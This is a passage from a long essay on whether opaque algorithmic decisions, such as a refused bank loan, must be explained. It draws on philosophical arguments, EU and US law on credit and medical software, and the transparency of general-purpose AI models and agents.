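Maria would probably have repaid, but the bank has not made an obvious mistake. Its calculation shows why it requires a score of 0.9 but not why hers is 0.87, so she can't tell whether her score depended on an error in her records, such as someone else's missed payment, or on something that shouldn't count at all. She also doesn't know what to do differently before she applies again.

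### Robbins's catch

In his article on envelopment, Robbins says that nobody should refuse someone a loan without an explanation, but his five facts do not show why. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins 2019) comes closer to giving a reason. It criticizes the principle that AI must be "explicable", meaning that people can get an explanation of its decisions. Microsoft, Google and many ethicists have endorsed some version of this principle.

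He takes the purpose of an explanation to be "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Someone who knows the considerations behind a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. Neither a description of the calculation nor the machine's good record would give them this control. If the world's best surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, her reputation does not explain why she did so.

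Robbins then argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who makes it. He expects his daughter to give a reason when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explicable. Similarly, he sees no need for an explanation when a bank's fraud detector blocks a card, because the customer can settle the matter by confirming the purchase. A refused loan can change the course of someone's life, so it needs an explanation whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

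Suppose a powerful loan model also produces an explanation for each decision. If it refuses applicants because they are short and live in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, a human reviewer should overturn the decision. If it approves them because they have low debts and a high income compared with their rent, the reviewer should let the decision stand. But the reviewer can do this only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable. In that case, Robbins says, a programmer could write those considerations into an ordinary program that anyone can read, without machine learning. If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, the explanation can't show whether the decision was right. He concludes that opaque models should not make decisions that require an explanation.

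Robbins accepts that explanations can still teach people something. If one showed that a medical model relied on the exact colour of a patient's eyes, researchers could test whether eye colour indicated the disease. If it did, doctors and ordinary programs could then use it.

### Do known considerations make machine learning unnecessary?

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) agree with Robbins that the demand for reasons applies to the decision, but they reject his argument that we don't need machine learning if we already know which considerations are acceptable. A law school might agree to consider only an applicant's college grades and admission test score without knowing how much weight to give each. Machine learning could find the combination that best picks out talented students. Similarly, a bank may know that income and debts both matter without knowing how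 much extra income makes up for a given debt.

That is a good reason to use machine learning but not to use an opaque model. A learning procedure can also find the weights for a short formula, which the bank could print on the application form. Robbins could accept this reply and still insist that the finished rule be readable.

His argument is weaker for considerations that people know but cannot program. The case workers at the Danish Business Authority know what a signature looks like, but writing a rule by hand that finds one in a list of pixels is very hard. People can program the considerations they know when the data are figures in a table, but often cannot when the data are pictures or speech.

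The catch is also weaker because people may be able to recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A teacher can reject an essay for plagiarism without a complete theory of what makes essays good. If an explanation showed that Maria's score was lower because of the district she lives in, a reviewer could object to that without deciding how much each of her other 59 answers should count. A reviewer might not notice an odd combination of answers that stands in for race. But explanations that expose some unacceptable reasons are still useful, and an ordinary program could not replace them unless someone could also write down the acceptable reasons.

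For loans, Robbins's conclusion is more defensible than his argument for it. Loan applications consist mostly of figures and categories, and readable models usually perform about as well as opaque ones on such data. A bank therefore has little to gain from a model it can't explain. The catch doesn't settle what to do when an opaque model is much better than any readable one.

### A duty with exceptions

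Medical ethicists often work with four principles: do good, avoid harm, respect patients' autonomy and treat people justly. Floridi and colleagues proposed explicability as a fifth for AI. Critics reply that it is redundant, since a doctor who must avoid harm already has a reason to understand the tools they use. Its defenders answer that the other four can't be applied without it, because a hospital that doesn't understand its model may be unable to tell whether the model harms patients or who is responsible if it does.

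This defence is right about some cases. For instance, researchers needed a readable model to find the dangerous rule about asthma in the pneumonia records. But they could discover that the extra-care program was unfair to Black patients without an explanation of the program.

*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger consideration outweighs it. Accuracy might outweigh it in a diagnosis, or speed in an emergency. Cheon also limits the duty to morally significant uses, such as assessing someone for a job or a prison sentence. This answers Robbins's complaint that a general principle would burden harmless programs such as AlphaGo.

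Cheon and Robbins also disagree about who should receive the explanation. Robbins thinks it should go to the person who uses the algorithm, here the loan officer. If the bank told Maria that her debts were too high for her income, she would not know whether bankers consider that ratio a good reason to refuse a loan. Cheon replies that the officer needs an explanation to make an informed decision, and the applicant needs one to judge whether the system deserves her trust. An explanation can be necessary for that judgement even if she also needs some knowledge of banking. Maria also knows better than the officer whether the bank has the right figure for her debts. Robbins says that applicants should sometimes get explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

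Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, also base their case on trust. But people's trust in a system is a poor test of whether they have received what they are owed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) describes experiments in which people estimating quantities, or predicting which songs would be popular or which couples would be attracted to each other, followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) cites research showing that people also trust decisions more when they receive a plausible explanation. Such an explanation may be false, so a bank could win Maria's trust without telling her anything useful. Cheon's condition that the trust be *warranted* is therefore essential.

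### Looking after one's own interests

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts from people's need for "informed self-advocacy", which covers being able to have a say in the rules, plan their lives to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that have power over them. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C., introduced a model to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and secret, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

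To establish a right, Vredenburgh has to show that it protects an important interest under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. An obvious alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. Most people given the same hint, but without a lawyer in the family, would not have known they had grounds to complain. They would have needed to hear why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

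Vredenburgh argues that people should receive the general rules, the main reasons for them, and information about what usually leads to a good result, but not a full account of how the institution reached each decision. A scheme in Australia shows why this can be enough. The government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments, and the algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they were entitled to full benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing more about how the algorithm had handled their own case.

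People would also get free help from experts. Welfare claimants in Indiana could once ring a caseworker to find out which document was missing or where they had forgotten to sign. After the state automated the process, they received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. An adviser who deals with many claimants can also spot a pattern of unfair decisions that no single claimant could see.

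On this account, what the bank owes Maria depends partly on the society she lives in. An explanation matters more if people need loans to get an education, and less if there are many lenders with different criteria, since she can then go elsewhere. When an institution distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out any procedure so opaque that people can't learn how to meet its rules, and Vredenburgh counts credit as an entitlement. This gives Robbins the reason he needs to exclude opaque loan models, which is that people must be able to plan around the rules that govern their lives.

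The proposal is harder to carry out when nobody can state the rules. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that approximates the opaque one. Suppose the bank receives 20,000 applications a year and finds a short rule that gives the same answer as its model in 95% of cases. For the other 1,000 applicants, the rule would give the opposite of the decision they received. Those applicants would have good reason to ask for an explanation, and the rule could not provide one.

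Information about what usually leads to a good result has a different drawback, because it may not show Maria how to raise her score. Vredenburgh means information about the causes of repayment, not of a high score, partly to stop people from gaming the system. If the bank announced that applicants with a landline scored higher, people might install one without becoming any more likely to repay. But Maria could follow good advice about managing her money and become a safer borrower without her score changing. To plan her next application, she also needs to know how the model would respond to the changes she makes.

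### What would change the score?

Vaassen's argument centres on that need. Vaassen calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causes of its outputs. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second or make it more or less likely. So people who don't know the causes of a decision don't know how to influence it.

Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is fair and chooses better than any team of people could. Applicants can ask to be reassessed by a different method, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to study harder, go abroad for a year or stay in the student union. Removing bias, improving accuracy and allowing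 appeals would not solve this problem. Vaassen calls the problem a loss of autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals.

The bank does not have to open its model to help Maria. It can change one answer on her form at a time and run the model again. Suppose it gets these results:

| Change to Maria's application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| She pays off her card debt from her savings | 0.88 |
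| She pays off the debt from her salary and keeps her savings | 0.91 |
| She stays in her job for two more years | 0.90 |
| She asks for $7,000 instead of $10,000 | 0.92 |
| She moves to another district | 0.90 |

Maria now has several ways to reach 0.9 and can choose the one that suits her. Vaassen thinks people should have this choice, because the smallest change to the answers on a form may not be the easiest one to make. For some families, a better-paid job is easier to find than a home in a different area. The table also shows why the bank has to choose realistic changes. Paying off the debt helps much less if the money comes out of Maria's savings, and a program that changed only the answer about debt would not have shown this.

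If the last row shows that moving house would raise her score by as much as two more years of steady work, she also has a reason to ask whether the district should count.

These results support Robbins's claim that people can manage an opaque machine without following its calculations. But they are not among his five facts, since Maria could know all five and still be unable to work out a single row. They can also go out of date, because 0.91 may become 0.89 if the bank retrains its model while she is paying off the debt.

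Vaassen's argument helps to explain why an unexplained refusal seems worse than an unexplained diagnosis, which Robbins's appeal to serious consequences could not do. Maria wants the loan, and it is reasonable for her to try to get it by honest means. A patient wants a mole classifier to be right, rather than to learn how to get a "benign" result from it, so accuracy gives them most of what they need. They may also want to know how to avoid cancer in future, but that is a question about cancer, not the classifier.

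### A chance to challenge the decision

Maria's table would not help if the bank had recorded her income wrongly. She would need someone to correct the figure. Walmsley suggests that when nobody can explain how a system works, people should at least be able to contest its decisions. A person can show that a decision is wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it.

Walmsley describes three ways to arrange this. The simplest is to have a person review the decision. A judge, for example, can treat a COMPAS prediction as one piece of evidence and also hear the defendant's side. Developers can also ask future users, while designing a system, whether its results seem accurate and fair. Finally, they can treat successful challenges as errors and use them to retrain the model, much as a music service adjusts its suggestions when a listener dislikes a song. Walmsley admits the comparison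 is imperfect, since a listener and a music service both want good suggestions, while a defendant and the state want different things.

The bank would find it hard to learn from challenges. Walmsley suggests that a loan repaid despite a poor prediction could count as an error, but the bank could find such loans only by lending to some applicants below its threshold. If it learned only from complaints, it would learn most from the people who complain most, who may not be the people it treats worst.

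Human review also has drawbacks. It takes time, and Walmsley notes that reviewers may bring in their own biases. It works best when there is a fact to check, such as whether Maria missed a payment in March. If she says only that 0.87 seems too low, a loan officer who can't interpret the model can examine only the form, and will either make a new decision or repeat the old one.

Vredenburgh points out that an appeal is of little use to people who don't know whether they have grounds for one. Maria could check all 60 answers, but she would not think to question the bank's use of her district unless someone told her it mattered. The bank could make challenges much easier by showing her the data it used and letting her try changes like those in the table. Contestability is therefore a weaker substitute for explanation than Walmsley hopes, although the information it requires need not include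 the model's inner workings.

### Reasons that justify

Babic and colleagues think that people who demand explanations are asking for the wrong kind of reason. A *motivating* reason is what led someone to act, and a *normative* reason counts in favour of the action. They imagine a man who gives blood because the blood service will test it for a disease he fears he has. This explains his action but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk. In their view, tools such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but cannot, and people affected by a decision mainly need normative ones.

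Their comparison is with American appeal courts, where a judge generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made a legal error and gave sound reasons. The appeal judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor tends to favour the police, but reviews the reasons in the written judgment and does not try to discover what really moved the trial judge.

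Their main example is a patient called Tom, who needs a kidney and is low in an algorithm's queue. Knowing which variables moved him down would not show that he belongs there. A justification would compare how badly he and the other patients need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health it would bring. It might also exclude some considerations, such as race, whatever the consequences.

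Babic and colleagues illustrate an unjustified result with a queue of 100 patients waiting for organs. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and healthy. The other 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm gives the white patients the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. It is hard to see what could justify this order. If officials had drawn lots, they could at least say everyone had the same chance, though Babic and colleagues think drawing lots is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. They leave open whether a justification should concern the procedure, the results or both.

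They define a system as justifiable if people can give an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. Requiring this justification forces those in power to stop and think, and to give reasons that others can criticise. It also shows respect for the person who loses out, even if the decision stands. This fits Tom's case well, because there may be nothing he can do to move up the queue.

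The bank can already tell Maria that it would lose an average of $300 on each loan to applicants with her score. This is a normative reason that doesn't mention the model's inner workings, but it depends on the score. If her score of 0.87 is partly the result of the district she lives in, Maria can accept the arithmetic and still object to the decision.

The appeal-court comparison has a similar weakness, because the trial judge has at least written down some reasons. If the bank's staff make up a justification after the model has produced its score, they can probably find one for almost any result. Two applicants might have the same debts and income, and the bank might refuse only one of them, citing her debts. Her debts may be a good reason to refuse her, but they can't explain why the other applicant was accepted. To discover this, someone has to compare the two cases or change one answer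 and run the model again, which is a way of investigating what caused the decision.

Babic and colleagues admit that motives sometimes matter even in an appeal, for example if the trial judge took a bribe. Another of their examples counts against a sharp separation too. They imagine a system for allocating organs that is fair and transparent, except that patients who drive a red sports car have a lower chance of receiving one. Understanding this system would make people trust it less, which Babic and colleagues take as evidence that understanding does not guarantee trust. That is true, but the loss of trust would be a good thing here, because patients would have discovered that the system was arbitrary by learning how it worked.

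Robbins makes a related point about an algorithm that labels someone a dangerous criminal because of their race. Even if the label is correct, a judge should reject it. A complete answer to Maria would therefore include reasons that justify the refusal and some evidence that the model did not rely on considerations those reasons exclude.

### The case against a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They consider several versions of the right, including rights to an explanation of a single official decision and to a general explanation of a whole system. They conclude that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want. They also object that supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than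 for similar policies elsewhere. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, similarly doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want, and recommends judging them by their outcomes instead.

Another objection applies when nobody can fix the criteria in advance, as in choosing the most promising candidate for an unusual job. An explanation helps candidates protect their interests only if it is true and they can check it. But the best judgements may depend on subtle features that nobody has named, so both human experts and machines may choose worse candidates if they are limited to reasons that outsiders can verify.

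These objections have some force in Maria's case. If she worries about a mistake in her records, access to the records will help her more than an account of the model. If she suspects that the bank discriminates against her district, an audit of thousands of decisions would be better evidence than an explanation of one. And if the bank used a short, readable formula, she could work out for herself most of what she wanted to know.

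But judging the system by its outcomes would not tell Maria what to do before she applies again, and a system that is fair on average can still be wrong about her. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity is a weak objection when a system makes many decisions. If only one refusal in 200 were of this kind, a lender that refused 100,000 people a year would wrong 500 of them, and nobody could identify those 500 in advance. The cost of finding them matters more than their rarity. Having experts investigate every refusal would be very expensive, but running Maria's form through the model five more times would cost the bank almost nothing.

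## What do laws and regulators require to be known?

In the United States, Maria's bank would have to give her the main reasons for its refusal. In the European Union, she could ask how the bank had used her data to reach its decision, at least if no person had a real say in it. Both legal systems require more than the five facts on Robbins's list, but neither requires anyone to follow the calculation inside a model.

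### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

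Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, one of the introductory passages that state its aims, and recitals are not binding.

A case from Vienna largely settled the question. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that, according to the Viennese court, showed very good credit standing.

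The court's expert thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency would have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which requires the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The court added that telling her how far different data would have changed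 the result may be enough.

Maria's table of changes and new scores contains this kind of information, and a bank can produce it from a model that nobody can read. But the judgment still requires some knowledge of how the machine decides. The data the agency used are inputs, but the principles it actually applied are part of what Robbins means by "how". European law therefore lets a company keep the steps of the calculation opaque, but not the considerations behind the decision.

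The word "actually" rules out a plausible justification that the company makes up afterwards, but it is hard to find out whether a company has done this. If the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Review by an authority or court is a sensible compromise, but it helps only people who suspect that something is wrong. Most people who receive a false explanation will not have the clue CK had, which was a refusal that contradicted a good score.

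The right also depends on the decision being automated. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say that the phone company made the decision, and the phone company could say that it knew only the score. However, if a loan officer really weighs the evidence, these rules probably don't apply, even if the score misled the officer.

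### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty is the same whether a clerk or a model made the decision, as Robbins thinks it should be.

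A typical reason is that the applicant's credit card balances are too high compared with their limits. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. Maria would therefore learn some of the reasons she was refused, but not how much she would have to change.

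The reasons must be factors that the lender's system actually scored, but the commentary accepts various methods of choosing the main ones. One method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another compares them with all applicants. Suppose the bank used a simple scorecard, with these results for two factors:

| Factor | Maria's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
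|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | 20 | 38 | 32 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 28 | 31 |

Under the first method, Maria's main weakness is her card debt, where she is 18 points behind, compared with 13 for her time in the job. Under the second, it is her time in the job, where she is 16 points behind, compared with 12 for her debt. A lender that listed four reasons would probably mention both, but which one is "the principal reason" depends on the method, even for a scorecard that anyone can read. An opaque model doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate the contributions with a method such as SHAP, which involves further choices.

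In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. On that reading, American law forbids a lending model whose considerations are completely opaque, however accurate it is. The Bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents and cut back its enforcement, but the statute itself requires lenders to give reasons, and applicants can still sue. States have also acted. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over its use of AI in lending. Among other things, the state alleged that the lender had sent inadequate notices to people it refused.

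### What the EU's AI Act asks for, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires information about some systems before anyone uses them. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. One group includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, classify emergency calls or sort emergency patients. The Act excludes fraud detection from the credit category, and this exclusion is close to Robbins's distinction between a blocked card and a refused loan. A second group consists of certain products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices.

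The developer must state the system's intended purpose, which Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* defines as including "the specific context and conditions of use". This covers what Robbins calls "why" and much of what he calls "where". The developer must also write instructions for the organisation that uses the system. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, these cover the system's expected accuracy, circumstances that may create risks, its performance for particular groups, and technical characteristics that help explain its outputs.

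Regulators can see more, because the technical documentation has to describe where the training data came from, the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developers designed the system to optimise. The last item would have been useful for the American program that predicted the cost of patients' care when hospitals wanted to know how ill the patients were.

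The Act is less clear about how much anyone must know about how a model decides. A recital on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that organisations should be able "to understand how the AI system works". But the article, as summarised in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, requires enough transparency to understand the outputs and use them appropriately. A hospital might be able to do that by knowing when a model is reliable, so the article does not seem to rule out opaque models.

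Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) sets out a separate right for people affected by a decision. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, so it fills a gap in the GDPR. The bank could arguably satisfy the wording "the main elements of the decision" by telling Maria only that her score was 0.87 and that it required 0.9. But DATUREX's *Recital 171* (2024) says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and those two numbers would hardly give Maria one.

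Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Requirement | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and instructions for use | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 (credit, jobs, emergency calls); 2 August 2028 (products) |
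| Technical documentation | Regulators | The same dates |
| Explanation of a decision | The affected person | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Summary of training data for general-purpose models | The public | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |

The right to an explanation was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems were postponed, so people probably cannot use the right before December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, Maria would have to rely on the GDPR.

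The requirement to summarize training data is only about "what". The summary is also the only item in the table that goes to everyone, and it concerns models with no single purpose.

### Advice that a doctor can check

In American law, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on how opaque it is. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

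A program that recommends an antibiotic, and shows the laboratory results and guidelines behind its advice, could meet these conditions. If an opaque model made the same recommendation with nothing for the doctor to review, it would be a device, and its maker would normally have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was safe and effective. The law accepts either a doctor's understanding of the basis for the advice or evidence that satisfies the regulator. The mole classifier would need the second even if a doctor could review the basis for its output, because it analyses images.

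In guidance from 2022, the FDA suggested how software could let a doctor review its advice. The maker would describe the software's purpose, intended patients, inputs, development data and clinical test results, which come close to Robbins's list. The maker would also explain the program's logic in plain language and show what was known and missing about the patient. The FDA doubted that anyone could review a recommendation properly in an emergency. That seems right for the Copenhagen dispatchers, who had no time to examine the basis of an alert while a caller waited. The agency relaxed parts of its guidance in January 2026, but the conditions themselves are in the statute.

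The evidence a regulator relied on can go out of date when the maker retrains a model. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to authorise planned changes in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, the data and tests it will use for each new version, and the risks. It might plan to retrain a mole classifier on pictures from new cameras, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more melanomas than the old one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make that change without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

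This sets limits for future versions of a machine without requiring anyone to know how those versions will decide. Its value depends on the tests, which could contain the same shortcuts as the training data, such as surgical ink.

### Opacity by choice

Institutions also keep secrets that have nothing to do with the complexity of their models. New York City does not tell parents how its school lottery combines priority rules with random numbers. Officials say disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help parents game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that nobody should take such claims at face value.

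A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests and knows things the principal cannot see. Cofone and Strandburg regard public agencies as agents of the public. They extend this to private lenders, employers and landlords, because laws against discrimination give them public duties. A lender pays to improve its model and is embarrassed if the model's faults become known, while the people it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm from its errors. The lender therefore has a motive to spend too little on accuracy and then hide the resulting faults.

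Calling companies agents of the public is debatable, since a bank's managers also have duties to its owners. But the argument doesn't depend much on the label, because it only requires that the bank has a legal duty to treat applicants fairly and that outsiders can't see whether it does.

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as getting a good decision that one doesn't deserve. They think disclosure makes it a serious danger only if four conditions hold: the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is supposed to measure, the disclosure concerns something people can change, the change is worth the effort or expense, and it improves their result without making them more deserving. A bank's preference for applicants with a landline could meet all four, but a preference for people who pay off their card debts would fail the fourth, because paying off debts really does make people safer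 borrowers. Nobody can game the choice of training data or the type of model, since only the developer controls those.

The fear is sometimes reasonable. A tax office that published its rules for choosing whom to audit would help people cheat, and the Danish case workers found that fraudsters adapt even without such help. This is a reason to withhold the rules from taxpayers, but the tax office can still show them to an independent auditor.

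Trade secrecy also protects investment. If a larger rival could immediately copy an accurate diagnostic model that a small company had spent years building, nobody might pay to develop the next one. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy is best justified for accurate commercial systems like this, but point out that the law normally limits a trade secret by allowing competitors to take a product apart or invent it for themselves. Both are hard to do with a lending model, because competitors see only scattered decisions and lack the bank's records of past loans, which it may have collected at little extra cost in the course of its business. The secret can therefore last much longer than the investment justifies. An agency that builds a system with public money has no investment to recover from a market, so this justification doesn't apply to it.

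### Errors as a reason to ask for more

Cofone and Strandburg would start with a system's *error profile* to find out when a claim of secrecy is being used to hide something. The profile records how often the system wrongly gives people a benefit and how often it wrongly denies them one, with separate figures for different groups. They would make such profiles compulsory wherever the public has a significant interest in the decisions.

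| Error profile | What it suggests about the design | Claim to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in every group | A self-serving design is unlikely | Strongest, for a commercial system |
| Many errors of both kinds | Probable neglect, unless a rough method is good enough | Weak |
| Moderate, with one kind much more common | Perhaps a fair trade-off, which the institution should justify | Depends on the justification |
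| Moderate, with differences between groups | Likely neglect or bias | Weak, especially if a disadvantaged group does worse |

An overall figure can hide the last pattern. In one of their examples, a system is wrong 10% of the time, but it is 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. If $b$ is the second group's share of the cases, then

$$0.03(1-b) + 0.35\,b = 0.10, \quad\text{so}\quad b \approx 0.22.$$

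A company could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy while more than a third of its decisions about one person in five were wrong.

A suspicious profile would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the institution would have to answer. It would not prove wrongdoing, because groups can have different error rates even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that a bank lends only to applicants with high scores, and that in each of two groups 95% of high scorers and 80% of low scorers would repay. The first group has 80 high scorers and 20 low scorers, and the second has 40 and 60. The bank refuses 16 of the 92 people in the first group who would have repaid, or 17%, and 48 of the 86 in the second, or 56%. The bank should have to explain such a gap, and might be able to reduce it with better data.

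Wrongful rejections are often the hardest errors to count, and institutions have the least reason to care about them. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, which would cost money and could still go wrong if the reviewers shared the system's biases. They also say that publishing error profiles raises no legitimate concerns about gaming. That claim is too strong for fraud detection, where a published error rate could show criminals that they had a good chance of escaping. A regulator could still receive the rate in confidence.

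The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will produce some of this evidence when they take effect, because the instructions for use must include, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. But the instructions go to the bank or employer that uses the system, whose incentives are the reason for concern.

Cofone and Strandburg think developers exaggerate how much technical opacity prevents them from disclosing. Even if nobody can read a model, its developer can describe the training data, the objective and the main design choices, usually without helping anyone game or copy the system. Their argument also raises the question of why the machine is opaque, which Robbins's five facts leave out. If a bank chose an unreadable model when a readable one would have done nearly as well, the opacity is the bank's own decision, and the bank should have to justify it like any other.

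## Can general-purpose models and agents be kept within known limits?

A bank can say what its loan model is for, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude can't answer that question briefly, because people use the same language model to draft contracts, repair programs and plan holidays. Robbins left machines like this out of his account in 2019. He was discussing general AI, meaning AI that would outperform humans at just about any task, and he accepted that his conditions "would explicitly exclude such a machine". He wrote that general is the opposite of precise, and that a general AI would have many tasks, many kinds of output and unlimited inputs. He thought the exclusion did not matter, because general AI was "not even on the horizon". He compared the debate to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat, at a time when robots had only just learned to open doors.

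Robbins was wrong about how far off general AI was. His three reasons for excluding it all apply to today's models, which matters more than whether they meet his definition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years. If a machine that nobody can envelop is unacceptable, then under Robbins's theory so is one of the most widely used technologies in the world. He could accept that conclusion, but it gives little help to people who already use these models. For them, thenearer question is how many of his five facts they could still learn.

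### The five facts, seven years later

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. It usually runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot, but the facts look different once the tools are attached:

| Fact | General-purpose model in a chat window | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Known in part to the developer, mostly unknown to the public | The same, and often unknown to the company that built the agent too |
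| Inputs | Any text, and often pictures or sound | Also every page, file and message it opens |
| Outputs | Any text | Also anything its tools can do |
| Function | To help with almost anything | To complete whatever task the user sets |
| Boundaries | The conversation | Whatever its accounts, permissions and connections allow |

Most of these entries are true but nearly useless. "Any text" correctly describes the inputs but excludes nothing. A developer can publish a list of forbidden uses, but that leaves every other use permitted. People can still test a general-purpose model, but they have to test each use separately, because a high score in mathematics doesn't show how well the model summarises a patient's records.

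The chat window provides one boundary, because the model's words go to a person who decides what to do with them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

### What the developers disclose

Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data. Seven companies submitted reports about their main model as of May 2025, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two people independently scored each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, and their replies raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

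| Subject | Indicators | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, including training data | 34 | 9.2 | 0 and 34 |
| The model, its risks and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 and 28 |
| Use of the model and its effects | 36 | 17.8 | 7 and 33 |

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. This drop exaggerates the change. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged, partly because they thought the old ones gave points for useless statements. They also added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the average would be about 49.

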